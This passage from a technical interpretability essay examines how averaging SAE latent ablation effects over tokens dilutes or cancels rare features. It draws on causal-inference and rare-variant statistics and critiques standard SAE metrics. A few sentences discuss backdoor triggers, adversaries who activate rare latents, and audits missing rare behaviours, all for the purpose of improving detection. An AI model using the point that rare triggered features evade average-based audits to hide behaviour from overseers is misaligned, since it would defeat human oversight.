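Resample ablation replaces the activation with one drawn from another input. This switches the latent off for a share $p(1-p)$ of tokens and on for an equal share, so it inserts one false firing for every real one it removes. Li and Janson call losing information "deletion" and inserting false information "spoofing". A resampling score mixes the two, and dividing by $p$ doesn't separate them.

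Delisle and Tan compared two resampling rules on the same SAEs. One replaced every activation with a random draw, zeros included. The other replaced only positive activations, using other positive ones. For each rule, they measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring latents had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random seed. In GPT-2 the share was 4% under the first rule and 83% under the second, so about 40 of the 50 latents must have differed between the two rankings. In Gemma-2-9B it was 92.5% under both. The replacement rule can therefore greatly change a ranking, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing tokens where a latent is silent, because the first rule also switches active latents off.

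### Dilution in a real ranking

Delisle and Tan also ranked latents by their mean effect under zero ablation. In nine models, the average effect among the top 50 latents was between 0.016 and 0.110 nats per prediction. These averages were partly an artefact. In the middle layers of these models, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in activations. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different set of latents, and removing one of them upsets the balance between the rest. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with the direction, the averages fell to between 0.005 and 0.025 nats. B's score of 0.000005 is one thousandth of the lowest of these averages.

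A larger conditional effect couldn't close this gap. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens goes from certainty about the correct token to a uniform guess, its loss increases by about 11 nats. A latent with an effect of that size would need to fire on about 1 token in 2,200 to average 0.005 nats. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would need an effect of 5,000 nats per firing. A confidently wrong prediction can raise the loss by more than 11 nats, but not by anything close to 5,000. Including the effects on later tokens wouldn't make up the difference either, since the texts were at most 128 tokens long. Below a certain frequency, a latent can't reach the top of such a ranking, however much it changes the output.

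Voting across inputs similarly hides effects confined to a few of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. They built a circuit for the whole task from the neurons that appeared in at least half of these sets. The median example had only about 4% of its own set in the task circuit. When they used whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of neurons, the median was 78% or 89%, depending on the attribution method.

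A 50% vote excludes from the task circuit any neuron that matters on only 1% of examples, however much it matters on those. But the excluded neurons weren't necessarily decisive, since each example's set contained more than 20,000 neurons, many of which may have had little effect. Removing the shared neurons still lowered accuracy on most tasks.

### Cancellation

An average can also be small because large effects with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a latent fires on sarcasm, and the measured output is the logit of "positive" minus that of "negative" in a review classifier. Ablating the latent makes the classifier treat sarcastic reviews as sincere, which raises the output by 3 on sarcastic praise and lowers it by 3 on sarcastic complaints. If the two kinds of review are equally common, the mean effect is zero, even when the average includes only reviews on which the latent fires.

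Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *AtP* when estimating how much each part of a model contributes to a behaviour. They define a part's contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect, $|\mathbb{E}[\delta]|$. But for their gradient-based estimates, they take the absolute value on each pair of prompts before averaging, $\mathbb{E}[|\delta|]$, which makes cancellation across prompts less likely. In the sarcasm example, this changes the score from 0 to $3p$.

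Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a latent that helps the model and one that harms it can get the same score. It also favours latents that fire often. When a common latent's small effects are as often positive as negative, its signed mean is near zero, but its absolute effects add up. Taking the absolute value doesn't increase the size of a rare latent's mean effect if all its effects have the same sign, so that latent can fall in the ranking.

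Squaring effects also prevents cancellation, but not dilution, because $\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = p\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2 \mid f>0]$. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image models, includes a latent only if the squared effect of ablating it is at least $10^{-8}$ of the output's squared size. If we apply this limit to totals over a set of images, a latent that changes the output by 10% of its size on one image in a million barely meets it.

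Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. A component can push the output one way directly and the other way through later layers. If the direct effect is +3 and the indirect effect is −2.8, the true total is 0.2. A gradient estimate that overstates the size of the indirect effect by 7% gives a total of almost zero. Unlike dilution, this error occurs before any averaging over inputs. Kramár and colleagues reduced such errors by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

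### Absence from the sample

So far the averages have been exact, but researchers have to estimate them from a finite sample. If firings are independent, the chance that a latent never fires in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \;\approx\; e^{-pN}.$$

Delisle and Tan ranked latents on about 32,768 tokens. B would have a 97% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, in which case its measured effect would be zero. If B fired once, its measured mean would be 5/32,768, or about 0.00015 nats, which is 30 times its true mean but still below A's. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but in any one sample of this size it is either zero or far too high.

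If a latent never fires in a sample, we can still bound how often it fires. Setting the probability of seeing no firings, $e^{-pN}$, to 0.05 and solving for the frequency $p$ gives $p = -\ln(0.05)/N \approx 3/N$. If the true frequency were higher than this, a sample without firings would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so $3/N$ is a 95% upper bound on the frequency.

| Tokens examined | Chance that B never fires | Upper bound on $p$ after seeing no firings |
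|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 97% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 3 million | 5% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 1 in 3.3 million |

Measuring a latent's effect takes more data than detecting it. A latent that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens will fire ten times, on average, in $10/p$ tokens, which is 100 tokens for A and 10 million for B. A sample that size has a 97% chance of containing at least five firings. Noisy measurements can require even more tokens.

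The 32,768 tokens in Delisle and Tan's ranking sample came from 75 articles, so the effective sample size for a latent that tracks an article's topic is 75. If such a latent never fired in the sample, that would only show that its topic probably appears in fewer than 4% of articles.

Behavioural tests have the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites work by Williams and others that estimated how often undesired behaviour occurs in deployment-like conversations and acknowledged that direct evaluation has poor resolution for infrequent behaviours. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls evaluation sets of billions of queries intractable and extrapolates from smaller ones. Extrapolation works if the rare cases continue a trend visible in the smaller set, but a feature with one unusual trigger may not follow such a trend.

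### When the mean is the right number

A small mean effect isn't always misleading. Suppose an engineer must remove either A or B to save memory, the model will process the same kind of text as before, and every nat of added loss is equally bad. Over a billion tokens, removing A adds 1,000,000 nats of loss and removing B adds 5,000, so the engineer should remove B. The population mean is the right measure for this choice because it weights each effect by how often it occurs.

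The mean is also the quantity that training minimises, and using it doesn't require anyone to decide which errors are worse. It also accounts for how often a latent matters. A ranking by conditional effect alone would put a latent whose removal raises the loss by 6 nats on one token in a quadrillion above B, though hardly anyone would ever encounter that effect. Even so, an engineer who removes many rare latents because each has a small mean effect should add those effects up. If they don't interact, removing 200 latents like B raises the mean loss as much as removing A.

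The argument for the mean fails when some errors do more harm than others. Cross-entropy loss gives 5 nats on a comma the same weight as 5 nats on the token that determines whether a program deletes a user's files.

It also fails when the inputs change. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses the hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggests building evaluation sets from earlier usage or small beta tests. But a new product or group of users can make a rare latent common. If B started firing on 1 token in 5,000, its mean effect would equal A's.

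An adversary who knows what activates a latent is a more extreme case, because how often the latent fires in ordinary text is then a poor guide to how often it will fire. Its frequency in ordinary text still affects how easily the adversary could have found the trigger by chance.

### Weighting by cost and use

One formula covers all these cases. Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs that the model will actually receive, $p_Q$ the latent's firing frequency on those inputs, and $c(x)$ the cost of one nat of extra loss on input $x$. The expected cost of ablating the latent is

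$$V \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[c(x)\,\delta(x)\big] \;=\; p_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[c(x)\,\delta(x)\mid f(x)>0\big].$$

If $Q$ matches the test data and $c$ is 1 everywhere, $V$ is the population-mean effect. If an adversary makes the latent fire on every input and $c$ is still 1, $p_Q = 1$ and $V$ is the conditional effect on the inputs the adversary chooses. A capable adversary would choose the most damaging inputs, which pushes $V$ towards the largest effect any input can produce.

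For the two latents, with A's frequency and costs held fixed:

| Situation | $V$ for A | $V$ for B |
|---|---|---|
| Test data, equal costs | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| B's errors cost 1,000 times as much per nat | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| B fires on 1 token in 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| Both changes together | 0.001 | 2.5 |

B overtakes A once its cost per nat, its frequency, or the product of the two increases more than 200-fold.

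A researcher can't learn $c$ or $Q$ from the model. People disagree about costs, and a high enough cost can put almost any latent at the top of the list. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know how often an attacker will use it. Reporting only the population mean also involves these judgements, because it amounts to assuming equal costs and unchanged inputs. Reporting $p$ and the conditional effect separately lets readers apply their own frequencies and, if the effects are broken down by type of input, their own costs.

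## The same problem in causal inference and statistics

When a treatment works for only a few of the people in a trial, averaging over everyone dilutes its effect. Medical and social researchers have studied this problem for decades, and several of their remedies also apply to rarely firing latents.

### Average and conditional treatment effects

Causal inference assigns each person two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. The effect on that person is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of these effects over everyone, and the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is their mean over people with characteristics $x$, such as a certain age:

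$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)], \qquad \tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x].$$

As Imbens and Angrist (1994) point out, nobody observes the same individual's outcome both with and without treatment. A randomised trial gets around this by making the treated and untreated groups comparable, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect (ATE).

The mean effect of ablating a latent over all inputs is an average treatment effect (ATE). The conditional effect is a conditional average treatment effect (CATE) in which $x$ indicates whether the latent fires. Yang, Li and colleagues prove in *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects Without Causal Heuristics* that the effect on any group is the average of the effects on its parts, weighted by their shares of the group. The identity for zero ablation is the special case in which the effect is exactly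 zero on the inputs where the latent doesn't fire.

### Causal quartets

Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, drew four plots of individual effects, all with an average of 0.1:

| Pattern | Individual effects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 for everyone | Few realistic cases |
| Mild variation | Between 0 and 0.2 | A medical treatment whose benefit depends on unmeasured traits |
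| Strong variation | Some positive, some negative | A teaching method that helps most students but hinders some |
| Occasional large effects | Zero for most people, large for a few | A promotion that works only on the few customers who know about it |

A rarely firing latent with a large conditional effect has a large effect on only a few inputs. The sarcasm latent's effects varied strongly and cancelled out.

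In an earlier version of the paper, Gelman and colleagues describe a doctor who was planning a trial of a drug for high-risk coronavirus patients and expected it to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Suppose survival is 30% without the drug and 55% with it. Out of 1,000 patients, the drug might save 250 and make no difference to the other 750, of whom 300 would live and 450 would die either way. Or it might save 350 and kill 100, which gives the same average effect.

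The average therefore depends on which patients enrol. The doctor planned for 126 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point benefit. If the drug could save only 10% of the patients who enrolled, he would need about 780.

Researchers still have good reasons to report averages. A randomised trial estimates the average effect without bias. Under assumptions that Gelman and colleagues consider reasonable, estimating a difference in effect between groups, called an interaction, takes 16 times as many people as estimating the average effect.

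### Trials in which few people take the treatment

Some people in a trial don't take the treatment they're assigned. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of the assignment, whether or not people follow it. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993) shows how this average effect relates to the effect of the treatment itself.

They sort people by what they would do under each assignment. Compliers take the treatment only if assigned to it. Always-takers take it regardless, never-takers refuse it regardless, and defiers do the opposite of what researchers assign. The result rests on these assumptions:

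- Assignment is random, and one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else.
- Assignment affects the outcome only by changing whether the person takes the treatment. This is the exclusion restriction.
- There are no defiers, and there are at least some compliers.

Assignment then makes no difference to always-takers or never-takers. If compliers are a share $\pi_c$ of the population and the treatment's average effect on them is $\tau_c$, the intention-to-treat effect is

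$$\mathrm{ITT} = \pi_c\,\tau_c + (1-\pi_c)\times 0 = \pi_c\,\tau_c.$$

Imbens and Angrist call $\tau_c$ the local average treatment effect. In his lecture slides *Instrumental Variables (Take 2)*, Angrist (2014) describes intention-to-treat analyses as diluted by non-compliance.

For example, in a trial, McDonald, Hiu and Tierney (1992) sent randomly chosen doctors letters encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. About 31% of patients whose doctors got a letter had the vaccine, compared with 19% of the others, so about 12% of patients were compliers. Flu-related hospitalisation was 1.5 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors got a letter. Dividing 1.5 by 0.12 gives an estimated reduction of 12.5 percentage points for compliers.

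If the letter also led doctors to give other advice about flu, the exclusion restriction fails and the estimate includes the effect of that advice as well as the vaccine's. The division also increases the standard error, from 1.1 points for the intention-to-treat effect to 9 points for the complier effect, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

Comparing the people who took the treatment with those who didn't can mislead. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, gives an example in which 20 of the 100 people assigned to treatment don't take it, and those 20 are probably not a random subset. For the same reason, comparing a model's loss on inputs where a latent fires with its loss elsewhere mostly measures how hard those inputs are.

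### The cost of pooling everyone

Suppose that a share $p$ of people respond to a treatment, with an effect of $\Delta$ each, and that everyone's outcome also varies randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A trial assigns half of its $n$ participants to treatment. The expected difference between the two halves is $p\Delta$, and its standard error is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. An 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level requires the difference to be 2.8 standard errors, so

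$$p\Delta = 2.8 \times \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_{\text{pooled}} \approx \frac{31\,\sigma^2}{p^2\,\Delta^2}.$$

If a test can identify responders before treatment, the trial can enrol only them. It then needs about $31\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ responders, however rare they are, and finding that many means screening

$$n_{\text{screened}} \approx \frac{31\,\sigma^2}{p\,\Delta^2}$$

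people. Pooling everyone is more expensive by a factor of $1/p$, because non-responders add noise without adding any effect. With $\Delta = \sigma$, the numbers are:

| Share who respond | Participants if everyone is pooled | People screened if responders can be identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3,100 | 310 |
| 1 in 100 | 310,000 | 3,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 31 million |

At $p = 0.01$, screening 3,100 people and treating half of the 31 responders is as informative as a trial of 310,000.

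The test for responders doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it finds every responder but also flags 1% of non-responders. At $p = 0.01$, about half of the flagged people are responders, which halves the average effect among them. The trial then needs four times as many flagged people, but twice as many of the people screened are flagged, so it has to screen about 6,200 people instead of 3,100.

Cancer researchers face this problem with drugs that target a particular molecular defect. Jiang, Freidlin and Simon (2007), in *Biomarker-Adaptive Threshold Design*, warn that trials open to all patients may miss effective drugs because patients who don't benefit dilute the overall effect. When strong evidence shows that only patients with a certain biomarker benefit, researchers can enrol only those patients. When the evidence is weaker, restricting enrolment risks withholding a useful drug from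 other patients. Jiang and colleagues propose a design that enrols patients broadly, tests for an overall effect and looks for a biomarker level above which the drug works.

### Searching for the affected group

Often nobody knows in advance who will respond. If a group definition can require, exclude or ignore each of 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are $3^{20}$ possible groups, or about 3.5 billion. Some will show large effects by chance.

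McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018), in *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, proposed a search method called Treatment Effect Subset Scan. Methods of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. Compare each treated person with untreated people who have the same characteristics, and compute a p-value, the share of those untreated people whose outcomes were at least as extreme. If the treatment does nothing, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
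2. Score a group by how far the number of p-values below some cutoff exceeds the number expected by chance, using whichever cutoff gives the highest score.
3. Search for the highest-scoring group one characteristic at a time. For a characteristic such as region, rank the regions by their share of small p-values, then try the top region, the top two and so on. With ten regions, this means 10 trials instead of 1,023.
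4. Repeat the whole search on data with shuffled treatment labels to learn how high the best score gets by chance.

This method looks for any change in the distribution of outcomes, so it can find an affected group even when the group's average outcome barely changes. McFowland and colleagues applied it to Tennessee STAR, a well-known experiment on class sizes. One arm of the experiment added a teacher's aide to regular-sized classes, which researchers had generally considered ineffective. The method found a group of students whom the aide may have affected, though McFowland and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

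Researchers disagree about whether such a search needs special methods. McFowland and colleagues argue that decision trees, which repeatedly split people into groups, are poorly suited to finding small affected groups. A tree chooses splits that reduce its average error over the whole population, so it can predict well for most people while averaging a small affected group together with its neighbours. Yang and colleagues argue that an ordinary decision tree is enough. They prove that if the population consists of distinct groups, each with a uniform effect, the group with the largest effect must be one of them, so recovering the groups and comparing them is enough. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, a standard tree found the most affected group more accurately than methods designed for causal effects.

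The theorem assumes that the tree recovers the right groups, which is the hard part when a group is tiny. Splitting off a share $p$ of treated people whose outcomes are shifted by $\Delta$ reduces the mean squared error by $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. If $\Delta$ equals the noise standard deviation $\sigma$, the reduction is about 1% of the noise variance when the group is one person in a hundred, and about a millionth of it when the group is one in a million. A tree with ordinary safeguards against overfitting would probably reject the one-in-a-million split unless it had an enormous amount of data. McFowland and colleagues' objection therefore seems stronger for very rare groups.

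### Testing for a few effects among many

A related problem arises when researchers run many tests and expect only a few real effects. Suppose there are a million independent scores, each with standard deviation 1. Most are noise with mean 0, but 100 have mean 5. Those 100 raise the sum of all the scores by 500, which is only half of the sum's standard deviation of 1,000. The largest score detects the effects much more reliably. If all million scores were noise, the largest would exceed 5.3 only about 5% of the time, while about 37 of the 100 real effects should exceed that level.

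The maximum is less reliable when effects are weaker and more numerous. If 400 scores have mean 2.5, the largest score exceeds 5.3 only about 60% of the time. The sum does worse, because the effects raise it by only one standard deviation. Counting the scores above 4 works better, because noise alone should produce about 32 of them, give or take 6, and the real effects add about 27.

The higher criticism statistic, which Donoho and Jin analysed in 2004, looks for an excess of this kind at many cutoffs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq p_{(N)}$, and computes

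$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{i \leq \alpha_0 N}\; \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\big(i/N - p_{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\big(1-p_{(i)}\big)}}.$$

Here $i/N$ is the share of p-values at or below $p_{(i)}$, and $p_{(i)}$ is the share expected by chance. The constant $\alpha_0$, often one half, limits the search to the smaller p-values. Because the statistic is the maximum over all these cutoffs, researchers compare it with the values it reaches on pure noise.

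Donoho and Jin proved that, for a large number $N$ of independent normal scores, higher criticism detects real effects whenever any test could, even if their number and strength are unknown. The maximum score does as well only when real effects are very rare, fewer than about $N^{1/4}$, or 32 when $N$ is a million. The scores of latents in one dictionary are unlikely to be independent, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply. Higher criticism also shows only that some effects exist, so identifying the latents responsible requires controlling false discoveries.

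Geneticists often have too few carriers of a rare variant to test it separately. If 1 person in 10,000 carries a variant, a study of 10,000 people will contain about one carrier. A burden test pools the rare variants in a gene by counting how many each person has. With 50 such variants, about 1 person in 200 carries at least one, so the study has about 50 carriers.

Pooling variants causes dilution of its own. If only 5 of the 50 affect the disease, the average effect among carriers is a tenth of the effect of those 5. Variants that raise and lower the risk can also cancel. The sequence kernel association test, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2011, prevents cancellation by squaring before adding. If $S_j$ measures the association between variant $j$ and the disease, and $w_j$ is a weight, the two statistics are

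$$Q_{\text{burden}} = \Big(\sum_j w_j S_j\Big)^2, \qquad Q_{\text{kernel}} = \sum_j w_j^2 S_j^2.$$

The burden test is usually better when most of the variants matter and act in the same direction. Researchers could apply the same approach to a family of similar latents, such as the eleven San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. But someone would have to judge which latents are similar, whereas the variants in a gene are a natural group.

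An effect can also be confined to a few *outcomes*. In *Identifying Sparse Treatment Effects in High-dimensional Outcome Spaces*, Jeong, Fox and Johari (2024) used glucose traces from people with type 1 diabetes and artificially lowered half of the traces by 5 units between noon and 2 p.m. The fall averages only 0.4 units over 24 hours. The percentage of time in a healthy glucose range, a common clinical summary, did not show the effect when computed over the whole day but seemed to show it over two-hour windows.

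A researcher who doesn't know the right window can test many, but each extra test requires a stricter significance threshold. Jeong and colleagues split the data in two. They use one part to select the outcomes that seem affected, using the Lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. They then test only those outcomes on the other part. If the Lasso selects 3 windows out of 288, they correct for 3 tests instead of 288. The split also prevents a window from passing the test because of the same noise that got it selected. This method could also be useful for latents, since ablating one may change only a few of a model's tens of thousands of logits.

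### Using SAE latents to explain varying effects

In *From Tokens to Policy*, Cadei, Otchere and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to investigate why anti-poverty programmes help some people more than others. Surveys often omit local geography, so the researchers ran satellite images through a pretrained vision model and trained an SAE on its activations. They then treated the SAE's latents, along with the survey data, as candidate explanations.

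Testing each candidate separately selects too many. For example, if a programme works better near markets, road density will also predict its effect, because markets tend to have roads. Building a road to a place without a market wouldn't make the programme work better there. Larger samples make the problem worse by revealing more of these indirect associations, which Cadei and colleagues call an "experimental power paradox".

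The method, NEXIS, starts with no selected candidates. At each step, it adds the one that best predicts the remaining variation in the effect, given those already selected. When no remaining candidate passes a strict significance test, it removes any selected candidate that is redundant given some subset of the others.

Cadei and colleagues first tested NEXIS on photographs of faces with simulated treatment effects. The correct answer was two of the dictionary's 9,216 latents, one for hats and one for eyeglasses. As the sample grew, testing each latent separately flagged more irrelevant latents, while NEXIS got closer to the correct pair.

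The paper then applied NEXIS to real programmes. In Uganda, 71 of 170 candidates passed a separate test for one outcome and 45 passed for another. NEXIS kept three for the first outcome and one for the second. In Ghana, it reduced 18 candidates to two latents, which a vision-language model labelled as seasonal waterways and closed-canopy forest. In communities with seasonal waterways, the programme's estimated effect was several times the average. It was similarly large in the rare communities with forest patches.

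Nobody knows the true causes in Uganda or Ghana, and Cadei and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses to check in the field. The guarantee behind NEXIS also requires the dictionary to contain a separate latent for each true cause. Latents in language models can also be proxies, like the trigger detectors in Gaperon.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Zero ablation of a latent resembles a trial with non-compliance:

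| Trial | Zero ablation |
|---|---|
| Person | Input sequence |
| Assignment to treatment | Applying the edit |
| Taking the treatment | The edit changes the activation |
| Complier | Sequence in which the latent fires |
| Never-taker | Sequence in which the latent is silent |
| Share of compliers | Share of sequences with at least one firing |

The assumptions are also easier to satisfy. Zero ablation changes nothing when the latent is inactive, so it can't affect "never-takers", and there are no always-takers or defiers. But the exclusion restriction fails if the researcher discards the SAE's reconstruction error in only one of the two runs, just as it would if a letter changed patients' health without any vaccine. Using single tokens as units would also violate the assumption that units don't affect each other, because an edit at one token can change the loss at later ones.

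The complier effect in a trial doesn't show what the treatment would do to never-takers. Likewise, the conditional effect of an ablation doesn't show what steering would do on inputs where the latent is inactive.

The main difference is that researchers can observe individual effects in a network. Gelman and colleagues note that their quartets can't be drawn from raw data, and that even giving one person both treatments introduces problems such as order effects. In a network with fixed weights, an earlier run doesn't affect a later one, so a researcher can process the same input with and without the edit and subtract the results. Repeating this over many inputs gives the latent's actual distribution of effects, which could be plotted like a causal quartet.

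This also changes the cost of pooling. Take latent B, which fires on one token in a million and has a conditional effect of 5 nats. For simplicity, assume that its effect is the same each time and confined to the token on which it fires. The number of tokens needed for an 80% chance of detecting a nonzero mean effect depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Different texts with and without the edit, where losses vary by 3 nats | 11 trillion |
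| The same texts, where the edit also shifts the loss on silent tokens randomly by 0.1 nats | 3 billion |
| The same texts, where the edit leaves silent tokens unchanged | 8 million |

The first two requirements grow as $1/p^2$. The third grows only as $1/p$ because the silent tokens, though included in the average, contribute exact zeros and so add no noise. A single firing with a nonzero effect is enough to prove that the latent does something.

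More data would make the estimate of a rare latent's population mean more precise, but wouldn't make the mean larger. However, a researcher who has recorded when the latent fires can average over only those inputs, which is impossible in a trial where nobody knows who the compliers are.

This advantage depends on having the right latent. If a dictionary has no latent for a rare feature, nothing marks the inputs on which the feature is active, though a broader latent may fire on them and on many others. If that latent fires on one token in a thousand and the feature is active on one in a thousand of those tokens, the latent's conditional effect still dilutes the feature's contribution a thousandfold. The researcher can measure the effect of an edit on each input, but must work out what the strongly affected inputs have in common, as in a search for an unknown subgroup.

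## What the standard metrics report when a feature is rare

Researchers usually compare SAEs on a few standard scores, each of which is an average over tokens or over latents. Suppose two SAEs are identical except that the first has a latent for a concept that appears on 1 token in 100,000, and the second does not. The latent fires with a strength of 10 on those tokens. When the second SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations, the loss on each of those tokens is 3 nats higher, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of 20.

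### Unexplained variance

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the SAE's squared error by the squared error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

Many papers report variance explained, the complement of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The second SAE's missing latent leaves a squared error of about 100 on 1 token in 100,000, which adds 0.001 to the numerator of FVU. If the denominator is 1,000, FVU rises by one part in a million. In general, a missing feature with frequency $p$ and strength $m$ adds about $pm^2$ to the numerator, so a feature that is ten times stronger can be a hundred times rarer and have the same effect on the score.

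Because of the squaring, a few tokens with enormous activations can dominate FVU. Many language models produce such massive activations in a few coordinates at certain token positions. They give rise to the dominant direction that distorted the ablation rankings of Delisle and Tan. If that direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance, FVU splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

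The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the reported total, and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times that total. This approximation held to within 0.2% in every model measured.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction had about 99.89% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, which is about 890 times the reported FVU. These were fairly small SAEs, trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Published dictionaries vary a great deal:

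| Published dictionaries | Median ratio of FVU outside the dominant direction to total FVU |
|---|---|
| Qwen Scope, all tokens included | 98.8 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |

Much of the variation comes from preprocessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs centre and rescale each token's activation before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. Qwen Scope's developers removed extreme activations before training. At the early and middle layers Delisle and Tan tested, removing the largest activations (about 0.8% of the total) reduced the ratios from 92–220 to about 1.03.

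Fewer than 1% of activations therefore caused almost all of the discrepancy. Rare events can dominate an average if they are large enough. Massive activations are large enough to dominate FVU, but most rare features are not.

Reporting the variance outside the dominant direction is a sensible correction, but it does little to reveal that a rare feature is missing. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it would multiply the feature's share of the variance by about 890, so a feature that accounted for one part in a billion of the total variance would still account for only about one part in a million of the rest.

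### Average number of active latents

Written as a formula, the average number of active latents per token is

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f_i(x)>0]\Big] = \sum_i p_i.$$

The second SAE's $L_0$ is lower by 0.00001. In a 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a penalty on $L_0$ controls only the mean firing frequency, not how widely the frequencies spread around it. For example, a dictionary of 10,000 latents has an $L_0$ of 100 if every latent fires on 1% of tokens. It has the same $L_0$ if 100 latents fire on 90% of tokens and the remaining 9,900 fire on about 0.1%.

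Researchers often compare SAEs at equal $L_0$ so that neither has an advantage in sparsity, but the latents of a wider SAE then fire less often on average. If one SAE has 64 times as many latents as the other, its mean firing frequency is 64 times lower, so any score that decreases as firing frequency decreases will tend to be lower for its latents.

### Loss recovered

Loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. If $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ the loss with those activations set to zero, then

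$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{model}}}.$$

In the running example, the second SAE adds 3 nats on 1 token in 100,000, which raises the mean loss by 0.00003 nats. If zeroing the activations raises the mean loss by 7 nats, loss recovered falls by 0.00003/7, or about 4 parts in a million. Papers commonly report this score to three decimal places, so an SAE would have to lose about 230 such concepts to change the last digit by one.

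High scores are easy to reach because the denominator is large. Zeroing a layer's activations destroys most of the model's ability to predict text, and almost any reasonable SAE does far better than that. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 nats and the ablated model a loss of 9. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.14 nats scores 98%. That 0.14-nat increase could come from losing about 4,700 concepts like the one above, provided that no two fall on the same token, or from an extra 0.14 nats of loss on every token.

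Gao and colleagues convert the added loss into training compute, which gives a better sense of how serious the damage is. But the conversion starts from the mean loss, so it too can't distinguish a small error on every token from a large error on a few.

### Reconstruction settles before the features do

If loss recovered barely changes when a rare feature is missing, two SAEs could have nearly the same score but quite different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found such differences between SAEs trained on different amounts of data. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. They scored the SAEs with SAEBench, a public suite of tests, and compared the latents of each SAE trained on fewer tokens with those of the 500-million-token SAE.

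For the comparison, they paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent had a consistent counterpart if both pairings chose the same partner. It had a close match if the cosine similarity was also above 0.7 for both directions. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Interpretability score | Consistent counterpart | Close match |
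|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.833 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | Reference | Reference |

The two scores are for an SAE with 16,384 latents, 80 of which are active per token. The matching figures may come from a different sparsity setting.

Reconstruction settled early, while the latents continued to change. After 1% of the data, loss recovered was within 0.01 of its final value, but only about one latent in 45 had a close match. Most of the other scores moved up and down without a clear trend. For example, the accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a given concept was 0.732, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.765 at the four budgets.

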